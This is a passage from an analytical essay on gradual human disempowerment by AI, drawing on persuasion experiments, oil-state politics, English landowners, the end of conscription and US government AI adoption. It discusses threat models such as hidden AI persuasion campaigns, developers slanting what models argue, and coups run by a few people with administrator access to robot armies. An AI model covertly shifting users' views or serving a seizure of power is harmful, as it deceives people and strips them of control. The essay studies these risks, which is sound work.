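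In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted everyone again for a follow-up they had not preregistered. It drew responses from 2,782 people in the policy experiments, typically ten months after their conversation. Among them, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Participants in the donation experiment received another £1 after about four and a half months, and those who had talked to the AI no longer gave detectably more.

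### Why one point cannot be multiplied

Almost every assumption in the following calculation is doubtful. If a hidden campaign gained one point every eight weeks and lost none of it, it would move opinion by about 6.5 points a year and 65 in ten years, almost four times as fast as American opinion moved on same-sex marriage.

The most obvious omission is decay. If a campaign gains g points in each period, and a fraction r of earlier gains survives from one period to the next, the total eventually levels off at

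g ÷ (1 − r)

AI's persuasive effect in the British experiments fell to about a seventh of its original size in ten months. If it shrank at a steady rate, it halved every 3.6 months, and about 70 percent of it remained after each eight weeks. At that rate, a campaign that added one point every eight weeks would level off at a little over 3 points (1 ÷ 0.3), however long it ran.

But the decay may not be steady. People may forget most of a conversation within weeks and keep the rest for good. If one-seventh of each gain were permanent, the same campaign would add about 0.9 points a year, or 9 points in ten years, nearly twice the half-point a year that generational replacement might produce. A single follow-up cannot distinguish this pattern from steady decay. Both calculations also use the decay rate from open conversations, and the effects of hidden arguments might fade faster or slower.

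The effects of open conversations cannot be added up either. If each effect decayed steadily, someone who had one conversation every month and moved 12.9 points each time would level off 74 points from where they started. Few people have that much room on a 100-point scale, and the tenth conversation on a policy would probably contain little that was new. But repetition might make a change of opinion last when it would otherwise fade. Hackenburg and colleagues list this as a question for future research.

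The one-point shift is also weak evidence of which way public opinion would move, because the chatbot argued against whatever each user already thought, pushing supporters of the policy one way and opponents the other. A nationwide campaign of this kind would bring the two camps slightly closer together and might leave average opinion unchanged. To move the average, AI systems would have to push nearly everyone the same way.

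In politics, attempts to persuade people usually meet opposition. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans discuss a mistaken belief about economic policy with ChatGPT. A short warning that the AI was biased against the participant's party made ChatGPT 28 percent less persuasive, and people who saw it argued back more. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found that AI could strengthen belief in a conspiracy theory about as well as it could weaken it, but that later corrections reversed the increase in belief.

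This protection depends on somebody having a reason to send the opposing message. A party will warn its voters about an AI that favours its rival, but perhaps no party will warn them about an AI that favours leaving more decisions to AI. Hackenburg and colleagues note that even if everyone had equal access to the best systems, the companies that build them could give one side an advantage by deciding which positions their models will argue for. Humans would then still control the AIs that produce culture, as Davidson says, but those humans would be a handful of developers, and everyone else would have lost much of their say over culture.

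Exposure may grow as well. People who come to rely on AI for advice may start political conversations with it, although a chatbot cannot force such conversations on anyone. Three open conversations a year that a user asked for could easily affect beliefs more than eight weeks of hints.

### A policy, a party and a value

An opinion about a single policy often rests on a few facts, so a stream of new claims can change it. A value, such as the belief that people should govern themselves, affects judgements about many policies. Loyalty to a party or church also involves other people, who notice when somebody leaves. AI's advantage comes from supplying information quickly, so it should be smaller where something other than information keeps people committed.

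Experiments with voters give this some support. AEI, an American think tank, reports in *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* that six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. Brewminate reports that conversations about legalising psychedelics, on which few Americans have a settled view, moved opinion by 10 to 14 points. But the same researchers moved ratings of candidates by about ten points in Canada and Poland, so a vote is not always harder to shift than a policy opinion. PsyPost reports that about a third of the American shift remained weeks later.

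Similarly, Argyle (2025) found that persuasive AI messages made some people's policy views more moderate, but had weaker and inconsistent effects on a deeper attitude, their willingness to treat political opponents with respect.

Intelligibberish's *A Chatbot Changed People's Morals in One Conversation* (2026) describes an experiment by Yue Teng and colleagues in which a brief exchange with a persuasive chatbot changed participants' moral judgements, and the change grew over the following two weeks. If moral judgements keep changing after the conversation ends, the decay seen in policy opinions would be a poor guide to values. But two weeks is short compared with ten months, and a judgement given in a questionnaire is not the same as a value that a person will make sacrifices for. Lasting moral change after one chat would also be surprising, because most adult attitudes barely change over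 several years.

AI may be able to weaken people's influence over culture without instilling new values. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, conversations with AI made people less confident in their political views for up to 21 days, but attempts to make them more confident failed. Even if the AI industry could never make people enthusiastic about government by machines, it might still leave many unsure that they had good reasons to oppose it. That could be enough for automation to go ahead where officials already want it and public opposition is the main obstacle.

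### What a multi-year test would have to measure

A test of whether AI can change values would need to follow the same people for at least three years and randomly assign them to AI systems with different leanings. It should measure their views on a policy, their party loyalty and a few broader values, including whether people or AI systems should have the last word in government. The researchers would also have to record how often each subject came up in conversation. Otherwise they couldn't tell whether a weak result meant people resisted the arguments or never heard them.

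Some participants should lose access to the slanted system partway through, to help distinguish between the two patterns of decay described above. Both predict a total shift of around 3 points after three years, but their predictions would differ after a further year without exposure. Only about a third of a point would be left if gains fade steadily, compared with close to 3 points if a permanent residue builds up. Other participants should have a rival AI that argues the opposite case, to show how much of the shift competition cancels out.

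The study would need roughly 13,500 people in each group to reliably detect a shift of 0.034 standard deviations, or perhaps half that if researchers adjusted for starting views. Assigning people individually would miss how culture spreads between friends and colleagues, so some of the random assignment should be by town or workplace, which would require even more people. Few ethics committees would approve years of covert persuasion, but researchers could tell participants that their system might have a slant without telling them which.

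To settle the argument between Davidson and Kulveit, the researchers would have to measure demand directly. At the end of the experiment, they could give participants money to spend as they chose on news, entertainment and AI systems from all sides. If people chose much the same things whichever system they had used, customers would still be a check on producers, as Davidson expects. If they mostly bought more of whatever their assigned system had favoured, Kulveit would be right that supply had shaped demand, and consumer spending would give people much less control over culture than Davidson expects.

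## Oil states: what happens when revenue stops depending on citizens

A government that no longer needed its people's money could stop heeding them long before AI changed their opinions. Many governments already rely largely on oil and gas revenue, so there is evidence to examine. Hussein Mahdavy published the earliest modern study of these "rentier states", mostly about Iran, in 1970, and political scientists have argued about the idea ever since.

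A ruler who sells oil can raise money without citizens' agreement. He can keep taxes low and public spending high, which gives people less reason to demand a say in government. He can also pay soldiers well enough that they will silence those who demand one anyway. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil exporters had made less progress towards democracy than other countries. His later work links oil to longer-lived authoritarian governments, some kinds of corruption and, in poorer countries, violent conflict.

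Kulveit and colleagues think AI profits could have the same effect as oil revenue. Once AI systems generate most of the taxable income, a government gains less by educating its people and loses less by taking away their rights. A related argument, the "intelligence curse", applies to companies as well as states and holds that the effects will be worse than those of oil. Rulers of oil states have some reason to train their citizens for other work because the oil will run out, and they still need people to guard the wells and run the ministries. AI doesn't run out, and it might do those jobs too.

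### How fast the tax base would shift

Suppose a government taxes income from labour at 30 percent and income from capital, such as profits and rent, at 15 percent. These rates are only illustrative, but most rich countries do tax wages more heavily than capital. If s is the labour share, then

labour's share of tax revenue = 0.30s ÷ [0.30s + 0.15(1 − s)]

| Labour share of income | Tax from labour (% of national income) | Tax from capital (% of national income) | Total tax (% of national income) | Labour's share of revenue |
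|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 18.0 | 6.0 | 24.0 | 75% |
| 30% | 9.0 | 10.5 | 19.5 | 46% |
| 10% | 3.0 | 13.5 | 16.5 | 18% |

Capital becomes the main source of revenue once the labour share drops below a third. Employers typically pay the treasury the tax on wages every month or quarter, so revenue would lag behind the fall in the labour share by perhaps a year, however long the fall took.

The government in the example also collects a smaller share of national income. With a labour share of 10 percent, it would have to raise the tax on capital to about 23 percent to restore that share, and wages would then supply only an eighth of its revenue. If it left tax rates alone, the economy would have to grow by 45 percent for the government to collect as much money as before.

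Real governments have more kinds of tax. Across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, social security contributions supplied about a quarter of tax revenue on average in 2022, and personal income tax slightly less. Taxes on goods and services brought in almost a third, and corporate income tax about 12 percent. The share of tax revenue that comes directly from labour is therefore closer to half than to the 75 percent in the example, and somewhat less than half without the income tax that people pay on dividends and interest.

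People living on a basic income from the state would still pay sales taxes, but those taxes would only return part of the money the state had given them. A government that hands out 100 and takes back 20 in sales tax is 80 worse off.

Nor could it simply tax the remaining wages harder. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, cite a formula by the economists Korinek and Lockwood for the most that any tax on labour could raise, as a share of national output:

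(1 − α) ÷ [1 + ε(1 − α)]

Here α is capital's share of income and ε measures how strongly taxable labour income shrinks when the tax rises. If ε is 1, for illustration, the ceiling falls from 37.5 percent of output when labour receives 60 percent of income to 9 percent when it receives 10 percent.

Irwin and colleagues propose a tax on tokens, the short chunks of text that language models read and write and AI companies charge for. At a rate of 10 percent, the company would pay ten cents in tax on each dollar's worth of tokens. The country where the customer uses the AI would collect the tax, wherever the model runs. The cloud company that hosts the model would check the number of tokens. If that failed, the fallback would be a standard rate for that type of model or, as a last resort, an inspection of the model's inner workings.

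A token tax could fill the hole in the budget, but it wouldn't make the state depend on anybody's work. Saudi Arabia's government, which has relied on oil for some 60 to 75 percent of its revenue in recent years, can pay its bills, and its citizens cannot vote it out. The proposal does preserve a weaker tie between the state and its citizens. Irwin and colleagues would tax only final consumers, to avoid discouraging investment, so the government would still want people to have money to spend. But the exemption for business customers might not last, since firms could well buy most of the tokens and a government short of money would have reason to tax them too.

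### Thirty years after the discovery

Oil and dictatorship could be correlated without oil being the cause. A badly run country may fail to develop other industries and end up depending on oil. To get around this problem, Tsui (2011), in *More oil, less democracy*, used the timing and size of countries' oil discoveries, which depend heavily on geology. Most countries made their major discoveries within a few years, so Tsui could compare the trend in democracy before and after discoveries peaked.

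Three decades after discovering 100 billion barrels of oil, roughly what Iraq started with, a non-democracy was about 15 points below trend on a 100-point scale of democracy, which is the gap between Bahrain and Saudi Arabia. In the journal version, Tsui puts the effect at almost 20 points. Adjusting for oil quality and extraction costs nearly doubled the 15-point estimate, to about the gap between Jordan and Saudi Arabia. Few countries have reserves close to Iraq's, so the usual effect would be much smaller. Tsui found essentially no effect in countries that were already democratic.

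Tsui took the measurement 30 years after the discovery of oil, so the figure doesn't show how long politics takes to change once revenue arrives. At discovery, the government may not have earned anything yet. Giant fields typically take more than ten years to start producing. Many Middle Eastern countries made their main discoveries before 1950, and for decades afterwards foreign companies kept most of the profit.

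### Why two centuries of data pointed the other way

That last detail explains most of a long dispute. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, objected that studies comparing oil states with other countries may attribute to oil the effects of some other lasting difference between them, such as colonial history. They instead compared each country with its own past, using data going back as far as 1800. More resource income went with less democracy in only 8 of 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals. It went with more democracy in 19, and the other 26 showed no clear pattern.

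*The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross, 2014) reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data and found two problems with their study. First, they compared each country with its own past, which is a poor comparison if the rest of the world is changing. Oil states did become slightly more democratic after the 1970s, but states without oil became much more so. Second, they assumed that oil had the same political effect throughout the two centuries they studied. No country produced economically significant amounts before 1918, and until the 1970s a handful of Western companies captured most of the profit. Then governments nationalised the industry or forced the companies to accept new contracts. By one estimate, the governments' share of oil profits rose from 50 percent in the early 1960s to 98 percent in 1974.

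The chance that a country would become a democracy in any given year shows the break clearly:

| Period | Countries without significant oil | Oil producers |
|---|---|---|
| 1940–1980 | 1.67% | 1.74% |
| 1981–2002 | 3.70% | 1.56% |

At the later rates, a dictatorship without oil would last 27 years on average and one with oil 64.

Both sides were partly right. Oil had no visible effect on democracy while the money went to someone other than the state. Andersen and Ross's account is more convincing for the period since 1980. It is also more useful here because it dates the change in revenue separately from the change in politics. Nationalisations peaked between 1973 and 1976. The effect on democracy becomes statistically clear in the early 1980s and is largest in the middle of that decade, so politics lagged revenue by about ten years. The effect is almost five times as large when measured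 over five years as over one, which suggests that it built up steadily.

The ten-year figure is approximate. Oil-rich rulers mostly held on to power while other dictators lost it in a wave of democratisation during the 1980s and 1990s. If that wave had come later, the measured effect would have too. Andersen and Ross also lacked reliable dates of nationalisation for each country, and say they cannot prove that nationalisation was the cause. Among producers after 1984, oil accounts for only about 3 percent of the variation in democracy scores.

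### When the oil runs down

*Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) later timed the opposite change, in which governments come to need their citizens again. It followed 36 countries where oil production per person peaked and then fell for at least ten years.

Government revenue began to fall one year after the peak, and after ten years it was lower by about 10 percent of GDP. Pro-democracy protests and electoral competition increased over the first six or seven years. Killings and torture by the state didn't change at first, and declined sharply only after ten years. By year 15, democracy scores had risen about 9 points on a 100-point scale, relative to the general trend among the countries studied. The increase was about 13 points in countries that peaked after 1980, when governments had more oil money to lose.

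This study separates the stages better than any other oil study. It estimates a fiscal lag of about a year and a political lag of between 5 and 15 years. But the revenue figures cover only 27 of the countries, and the drop in revenue is only borderline significant. The political change also began before most of the revenue was lost, perhaps because people were reacting to the first cuts or expecting more.

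The direction of change also matters, as it did in South Korea. A government that could suddenly live on AI profits would still face elections and courts, and weakening them could take longer than it took oil-rich dictators to resist reforms they had never granted.

### Norway, Cameroon and Venezuela

Cameroon's oil discoveries peaked in 1977 and Norway's in 1979. Norway had been a democracy for more than 70 years by then, while Cameroon had been a one-party state since 1966.

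Listhaug (2005), in *Oil Wealth Dissatisfaction and Political Trust in Norway*, describes how Norway used its state institutions to bring the oil under political control. The government took a large part in production and taxed the industry to guarantee the state a big share of the income. It later set up a fund to save much of the money. Norway found far more oil per person than Cameroon did but has not become less democratic.

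*Oil discoveries and democracy* (Masi and Ricciuti, 2016) estimates how democratic Cameroon would have been without its oil discoveries. As in the podcast study, the comparison is a synthetic control, here a weighted mix of countries that had found no giant fields. On a democracy scale from 0 to 1, Cameroon stayed only slightly below the mix for about five years. The gap then widened, reaching 0.5 in 2014. Cameroon had scored just 0.125 before the discoveries, so its own score could not have fallen that far. The gap opened because similar countries became more democratic and Cameroon largely didn't.

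Much of the evidence on oil concerns people who failed to gain rights, whereas gradual disempowerment would take influence away from people who already have it.

Masi and Ricciuti got usable results for twelve countries, most of which fell behind on democracy in the long run. Brazil fell behind but caught up within ten years. Only India and Colombia had scored above 0.9 beforehand, and neither showed a reliable effect. Some of the estimates are hard to believe. Vietnam's gap of 0.63 is larger than Cameroon's, but oil is an unlikely reason for one-party rule there, because its discoveries peaked in 1975, when communist forces won the war and took over the south.

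Norway's democracy survived its oil windfall, but Norwegians kept their jobs, and taxes on the rest of the economy still supply roughly 70 percent of the state's revenue. Its experience therefore doesn't show that established democracies are safe, and nobody knows whether Norway's would survive if the government had no use for Norwegian workers.

Venezuela's history is another reason for caution. The country had been an electoral democracy since 1958 when it nationalised its oil industry in 1976. Elections remained competitive for more than 20 years, until Hugo Chávez took office in 1999 and began to concentrate power in the presidency. By then, years of low oil prices had impoverished voters and discredited the older parties, so the shortage of oil money may have done as much damage as the abundance. Either way, having been a democracy first delayed this concentration of power by about a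 generation.

People without political influence are not always poor. Irwin and colleagues write that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, but this is badly wrong about Oman. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compared Oman with Equatorial Guinea. The two countries had about the same resource income per person between 1995 and 2014, and autocrats who came to power in the 1970s ruled both throughout that period. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109.

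Omanis therefore experienced something like relative disempowerment, and many Equatorial Guineans experienced the absolute kind. Eibl and Hertog think rulers share oil money when they fear a revolt. Oman's sultan was fighting an armed rebellion when he began to build clinics and schools. If they are right, rulers' generosity also depends on people being able to threaten them, and a government with automated police would have less reason to fear a revolt.

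### How far AI money resembles oil money

A government with oil revenue can do without its citizens' taxes, but it still needs soldiers, officials and some workers, any of whom can refuse to do their jobs. In Iran, striking oil workers shut down most oil exports in late 1978, and the shah fled in January 1979. AI could replace the tax base and also do much of this work. Citizens would then lose power faster than in oil states, but only once machines could do those jobs, which might be years after the government stopped depending on citizens' taxes.

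The loss of wages would at first have the opposite effect. Oil money adds to what people earn, so a ruler can cut taxes and buy support, whereas AI profits would partly replace what people earn. In the tax example, revenue falls from 24 to 16.5 percent of national income just when millions of people need support. The countries that Andersen and colleagues studied became more democratic when money was short, and a government in this position would also have to bargain. Needing to bargain would lengthen the lag, but only until the government learned to tax AI properly. After that, the loss of wages would shorten the lag, because people who live on state payments can't easily defy the state.

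Most governments also don't own any AI. The leading developers are private companies, nearly all of them American or Chinese, and as Irwin and colleagues point out, multinational companies can record their profits in countries with low taxes. Governments elsewhere would be like an oil state in 1960, with a valuable industry whose profits went abroad. They would have to keep taxing their own people, which would lengthen the lag. A successful token tax would do for them what nationalisation did for the oil states. Countries may well need such a tax to avoid bankruptcy, but the more it raised, the sooner their governments could manage without taxing wages. Deciding in advance who controls the money, as Norway did, would matter more than the tax rate.

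AI profits might rise and fall, but unlike oil, they don't come from a deposit that can run out. This difference would have little effect on how soon people lost influence, but it would remove the process by which citizens of declining oil states got some of it back.

How quickly politics changes probably depends most on whether a country was already a democracy. In countries that were not, political change followed oil revenue within about 5 to 15 years. Norway has gone more than 45 years without any visible loss of democracy, and Venezuela's democracy lasted more than 20. Many of the people whose jobs AI threatens first live in established democracies, so the longer lags are the better guide for them, though neither Norway nor Venezuela stopped needing its workers.

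A long lag could still end suddenly. Duvenaud expects a fast loss of control to cut the gradual process short, and he told 80,000 Hours that this might be a coup after machines have taken over much of the military. Democracy scores like those used in the oil studies measure elections, freedoms and limits on rulers, so they could stay high until the coup even as the government needed its citizens less each year.

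## English landowners and the end of conscription: how long influence outlasts usefulness

English landowners and conscripted soldiers fit the gradual-disempowerment thesis better than workers in Norway and Venezuela do, because those two countries never stopped needing their workers. Britain relied less and less on farm estates during the nineteenth century, and most rich countries gave up mass armies in the late twentieth. Both groups had influence beforehand, so their histories give some idea of how long influence lasts once a group is needed less.

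### How the crown lost its power

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson argues that whoever formally leads the state will keep real power over it, so the danger is that a few people will gain too much power rather than that everyone will lose it. Kulveit replies with the example of His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, the British tax authority, which descends from the royal customs collectors of the thirteenth century. The king then had a large say in the duties and could spend the money. Today's king has neither power, although the office still collects taxes in his name.

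Kulveit expects AI to open the same gap between formal and real power. If government AI systems serve the state as an institution, officials will end up approving decisions they no longer make. If they serve one person, such as a president, the result will be a personal dictatorship, which he expects both citizens and the rest of the state to resist. Davidson asked why the officials wouldn't see this coming and change the systems' goals.

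Charles I saw a loss of power coming and tried to prevent it. Wars with Spain and France had worsened his quarrels with the House of Commons, according to a textbook from Macmillan, and from 1629 he refused to summon Parliament. History Hit's *Why Did Parliament Challenge Royal Power in the 17th Century?* explains that a king who could raise his own taxes was a real danger to Parliament, much as oil money later freed other rulers from depending on their taxpayers. Charles ruled without Parliament for eleven years, until a rebellion in Scotland left him needing an army he couldn't pay for. Civil war broke out in 1642, and his opponents executed him in 1649. The monarchy returned in 1660, but in 1688 James II lost the throne to William of Orange, who accepted that the crown could not levy taxes or keep a peacetime army without Parliament's consent.

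A commenter on *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that kings are a poor example of power slipping away quietly. Rebels killed or deposed the kings who refused to give up power, and later monarchs gave it up politely to avoid being killed. On this reading, the AI equivalent would be a violent takeover in some countries followed by surrender in others, which is much closer to the sudden scenarios that the gradual disempowerment thesis sets aside.

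The objection is right about taxes and the army, which the crown lost control of through two revolutions in about fifty years. It fits later events less well. After 1689 the monarch could still veto laws and choose ministers. Queen Anne was the last to veto a bill, in 1708. William IV dismissed a government in 1834, but the replacement couldn't win a majority in the Commons, and within five months he had to take the old ministers back. No British monarch has dismissed a government since. These powers fell out of use over about 145 years because ministers needed the Commons to vote them money. Fear of revolution probably sped this up, especially after 1789, but it is hard to see monarchs as surrendering to rebels when they stopped using the veto.

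A bigger problem with the analogy is that an AI system may have no aims of its own. Parliament could put pressure on Charles because it controlled money he needed and because its supporters had their own aims. An AI system that did all of a king's work but had no such aims would never withhold that work. Power would then pass to whoever gave the system its instructions, which is closer to Davidson's view than to Kulveit's.

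### How landowners outlasted farming

Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that the English aristocracy may be a better example than the monarchy. Aristocrats owned the land, had political connections and mostly knew the new entrepreneurs, yet they largely missed out on the wealth that industry created. The AI researcher Beren Millidge draws the same parallel in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*. He writes that landed aristocracies dominated almost every society before the Industrial Revolution but had a minor role at best within 100 to 200 years, and that in many countries this change was peaceful.

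Farming produced about a third of Britain's national income in 1801, a fifth in 1851 and 6 percent in 1901. Landowners' influence declined more slowly and in stages:

| Date | What landowners lost | What they still had |
|---|---|---|
| 1832 (first Reform Act) | Many seats in Parliament that patrons had controlled | A majority in the Commons |
| 1846 | Tariffs on imported grain | High rents for about 30 more years |
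| 1867 and 1884 (later Reform Acts) | Their weight among voters, as the electorate grew from about one man in five to three in five | The House of Lords, with its veto |
| Late 1870s to 1890s | Roughly a quarter of their farm rents | Mines, city land and shares, for those who owned them |
| 1911 (Parliament Act) | The Lords' veto | The power to delay most laws for two years |
| 1918 to 1921 | Much of their land, which they sold | The proceeds |

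People at the time thought a quarter of England changed hands in the sales after the First World War. That estimate is probably too high, but the share of farmland that farmers owned themselves rose from about 11 percent in 1914 to 36 percent in 1927.

The length of the lag depends on when one thinks landowners stopped being necessary. The Lords kept their veto for 60 years, or about two generations, after 1851, when farming was down to a fifth of the economy, and for about 35 years after the fall in rents.

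Landowners lost their income without anyone threatening them, unlike the crown when it lost its powers. Railways and steamships brought cheap American wheat to Britain, and tenants could no longer pay the old rents. Threats did play a part in the landowners' political losses. Riots broke out in several cities before the first Reform Act, and in both 1832 and 1911 the Lords gave way only when the government threatened to have the king create enough new peers to outvote them.

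The repeal of the grain tariffs is the most worrying part of the story. A Parliament full of landowners abolished them in 1846, when foreign grain was not yet cheap enough to do much damage. By the time grain prices had fallen that far, landowners no longer had the votes to bring the tariffs back. People might likewise give up a protection against AI while losing it seems harmless. A commenter on *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* suggests that landowners didn't defend their position more fiercely partly because they were individuals, not a class with a single interest, and many of them profited from industry.

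Some English landowners profited a great deal, so Duvenaud's impression that aristocrats ended up slightly poorer in absolute terms is doubtful, at least for those with coal or land in London. Another commenter points out that the heirs of European nobility are still very rich on average. Others reply that people notice only the families that kept their money, and that most of the old nobility has vanished from view. For the English families, the loss was mostly relative. Millidge thinks a minor rich person with a country house today probably lives better than a powerful lord did several hundred years ago.

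### Whether owning capital would protect people

Millidge uses the landowners to dispute the common reassurance that people will stay in charge of an AI economy because they will own it. He argues that new wealth tends to come from new kinds of assets, as it did when factories overtook farmland. Investors can't buy a share of everything, he says, because much of the growth comes from young firms that no index fund holds. He adds that managers usually control a company because they know far more about it than its shareholders do.

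Owners also struggle to capture the profits of a business they don't understand. A landlord knew what a field would yield and could set a rent that took nearly all the tenant's surplus. He had little idea what a factory on the same field would earn, so most of its profit went to the industrialist.

Small leaks of this kind add up. Suppose old owners capture a fraction c of the new wealth that their share of the economy would entitle them to. Each time the economy doubles,

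new share = old share × (1 + c) ÷ 2

If c is 1, their share never falls. If c is 0.5, each doubling of the economy cuts their share to three-quarters of what it was, so it halves in about two and a half doublings. That takes about 85 years at growth of 2 percent a year, roughly the Victorian rate, but only ten years at the 18 percent in Korinek and Suh's aggressive scenario. So the number of doublings may carry over from the landowners' case to an AI economy, but the number of years does not.

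Millidge nevertheless expects the transition to last many decades or even centuries, depending on how quickly AI systems can build power supplies, computers and other infrastructure. He also expects people's political power on Earth to outlast their economic power, as the landowners' did.

The best reply to Millidge comes from a commenter who assumes that somebody has found a competitive way to make AI reliably serve its owner. Owners would then be like aristocrats whose share of the capital came with an equal share of the industrialists and workers, all devoted to enriching them. That would push c close to 1, since most of Millidge's reasons concern what owners don't know and whom they can't trust.

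People can't always act on good advice, though. When Duvenaud spoke to 80,000 Hours, an ordinary investor had no direct way to buy into Anthropic or xAI. But as a commenter on *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* noted, such barriers would hold back AIs at least as much as people, so the likely winners are well-connected humans. Ownership also protects only those who own something. Most people's main asset is their ability to work, so a better precedent for them is conscripts, whose bodies the state once needed.

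### Railways, missiles and the mass army

Before railways, an army had to live largely off the land it marched through. Napoleon's armies moved fast partly because they would otherwise have starved. In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012) argue that railways removed this limit on army size and that precision weapons later made huge armies less useful. They collected figures on the forces of thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000.

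The average army of a great power at war grew from about 95,000 men in the seventeenth century to 480,000 in the nineteenth and 2.8 million in the twentieth. The French Revolution made little difference, though it is often credited with inventing the nation in arms. France had about 2.7 percent of its population under arms in 1794, compared with more than 15 percent in the First World War. The sharp rise came after 1859, when France first made major use of railways in a war. From then on, wartime armies were about 2 million larger on average. After 1970, around the time cruise missiles became practical, they were about 1.2 million smaller than in the period before.

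The evidence on railways is strong and holds up in a wider sample of 60 countries. Nobody disputes that the armies shrank, but the evidence linking this to missiles is much weaker. Great powers fought few wars after 1970, and the link between missiles and smaller armies disappears when Onorato and colleagues leave out the two world wars. They also found no clear link between cruise missiles and the end of conscription.

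While governments needed mass armies, they seem to have given men the vote partly in exchange for fighting. *The Martial Origins of Democracy* (Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2018) examined 47 occasions since the Napoleonic Wars when countries gave more men the vote. Conscription made this more likely, but only during a war. If rulers had extended the vote because they feared that armed men would revolt, the effect should have been largest just after a war, when the soldiers came home, and conscription should also have made other democratic reforms more likely. Ingesson and colleagues found no link with other reforms. The pattern looks more like a bargain in which men who risked their lives got a say in return.

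Governments didn't always reward military service with political rights. Black Americans served in both world wars, yet southern states kept most of their Black residents from voting until 1965. Being needed as soldiers gave Black Americans a good argument for the vote, but winning it took decades and a mass movement.

Taxes on the rich rose much faster. In *The Conscription of Wealth*, Scheve and Stasavage (2010) argue that mobilisation led to demands that the wealthy bear a fairer share of the burden. Figures from their paper, quoted by Michigan Radio, show that the top US income tax rate rose from 7 to 77 percent during the First World War. In France it rose from 2 percent in 1915 to 50 percent in 1919. The Cato Institute's *Taxing the Rich*, a review of the pair's later book, accepts that mobilisation and top tax rates rose together but finds the evidence for the fairness explanation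 thin.

### What happened when the draft ended

Britain called up its last conscripts in 1960. The United States stopped drafting men in 1973, France in 2001 and Germany in 2011. None of these countries took the vote away from the men it no longer conscripted. In 1971, after a campaign with the slogan "old enough to fight, old enough to vote", the United States lowered the voting age from 21 to 18. The draft ended two years later, but the voting age is still 18 more than fifty years on.

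High taxes on the rich did not last. According to EuropeNow's *Taxing the Rich*, supporters of these taxes were increasingly on the defensive once memories of the world wars faded. The top American rate fell from 91 percent in 1963 to 28 percent in 1988. The dates don't fit well with the idea that governments cut taxes on the rich because they no longer needed soldiers. The American cuts began in 1964, while the draft was still running. Germany cut its top rate from 53 to 42 percent between 1999 and 2005, several years before it suspended conscription.

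The contrast between votes and taxes is still suggestive. A legislature can easily lower a tax rate a little at a time, but to take away the vote, a government would have to act openly against people who can still vote it out. If AI makes citizens less necessary, benefits that depend on each year's budget are likely to shrink well before formal rights do.

The end of conscription, however, is a weak test of the gradual-disempowerment thesis. Governments that stopped conscripting men still needed them as workers, taxpayers and volunteer soldiers. Men lost only one of several sources of leverage, and the others may have been enough to protect their rights. Fifty years without any loss of voting rights is therefore little evidence of what would happen if people lost all their sources of leverage at once.

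Governments also didn't know whether they would need conscripts again. Sweden ended conscription in 2010 and began calling people up again in 2018. *Does universal conscription impose a civic penalty?* (Jakobsen and Serritzlew, 2026) notes that conscription has regained relevance since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. A government that may need its young people again in ten years has a reason to stay on good terms with them. Capable military robots would weaken that reason and could remove it.

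### Soldiers who can refuse

The war in Ukraine shows that an army can use drones heavily and still need many people. By early 2025, Ukrainian officials estimated that drones caused about 70 percent of casualties. Yet in 2024 Ukraine had lowered the minimum age for mobilising men from 27 to 25 because it was short of soldiers. Most of the drones had human pilots, and infantry still had to hold the ground.

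The United States, at least, has been slower than planned to deploy weapons with more autonomy. In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of autonomous systems within two years. By the deadline it had reportedly delivered hundreds. AI has improved a lot since then, so neither country's experience is a reliable guide to the next ten years. But both suggest that the number of drones an army uses is a poor measure of how many soldiers it could dismiss.

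Soldiers also protect people from coups, because they can refuse to take part. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that a coup is hard because its leaders have to convince so many people. If somebody declares himself president on the radio today, officials can call soldiers they know to check whether it is true. In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow sent tanks into the city, but members of the special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. A few people with administrator access to an army of robots could stage a coup without having to persuade anyone else.

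Ingesson and colleagues found no support for the common belief that conscripts guard democracy better than professional soldiers because ordinary citizens are harder to turn against an elected government. This might seem to count against Duvenaud, but professional soldiers can refuse orders too, so the comparison doesn't show what would happen if nobody in the chain of command could refuse. It does suggest that the shrinking of mass armies since 1970 has only slightly weakened democracies' protection against coups.

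This makes the loss hard to time. An army could replace nine-tenths of its soldiers with machines and still be hard to use in a coup, provided the remaining tenth controlled the weapons and could refuse orders. After decades in which automation seemed to do no political harm, the protection might then disappear within a year or two as the last few thousand soldiers were replaced. A legislature could guard against this by requiring officers in several separate commands to approve any domestic use of armed robots. It would be wise to pass such a law while there are still enough soldiers to enforce it.

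## Government use of AI in the United States and the United Arab Emirates

Even a government that could do without soldiers would still need people to write its rules, pay its benefits and license its businesses. The United States and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), which have very different political systems, are both starting to use AI for this work. So far, their use of AI has grown much faster than their ability to do without the people who do it.

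### What 3,611 uses amount to

US agencies must list their uses of AI each year for the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House. They listed 3,611 uses for 2025, up 105 percent from 1,757 in 2024, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, puts the growth at 69 percent, apparently because it uses a fuller 2024 count of about 2,130. It also finds five times as many uses in 2025 as in 2023.

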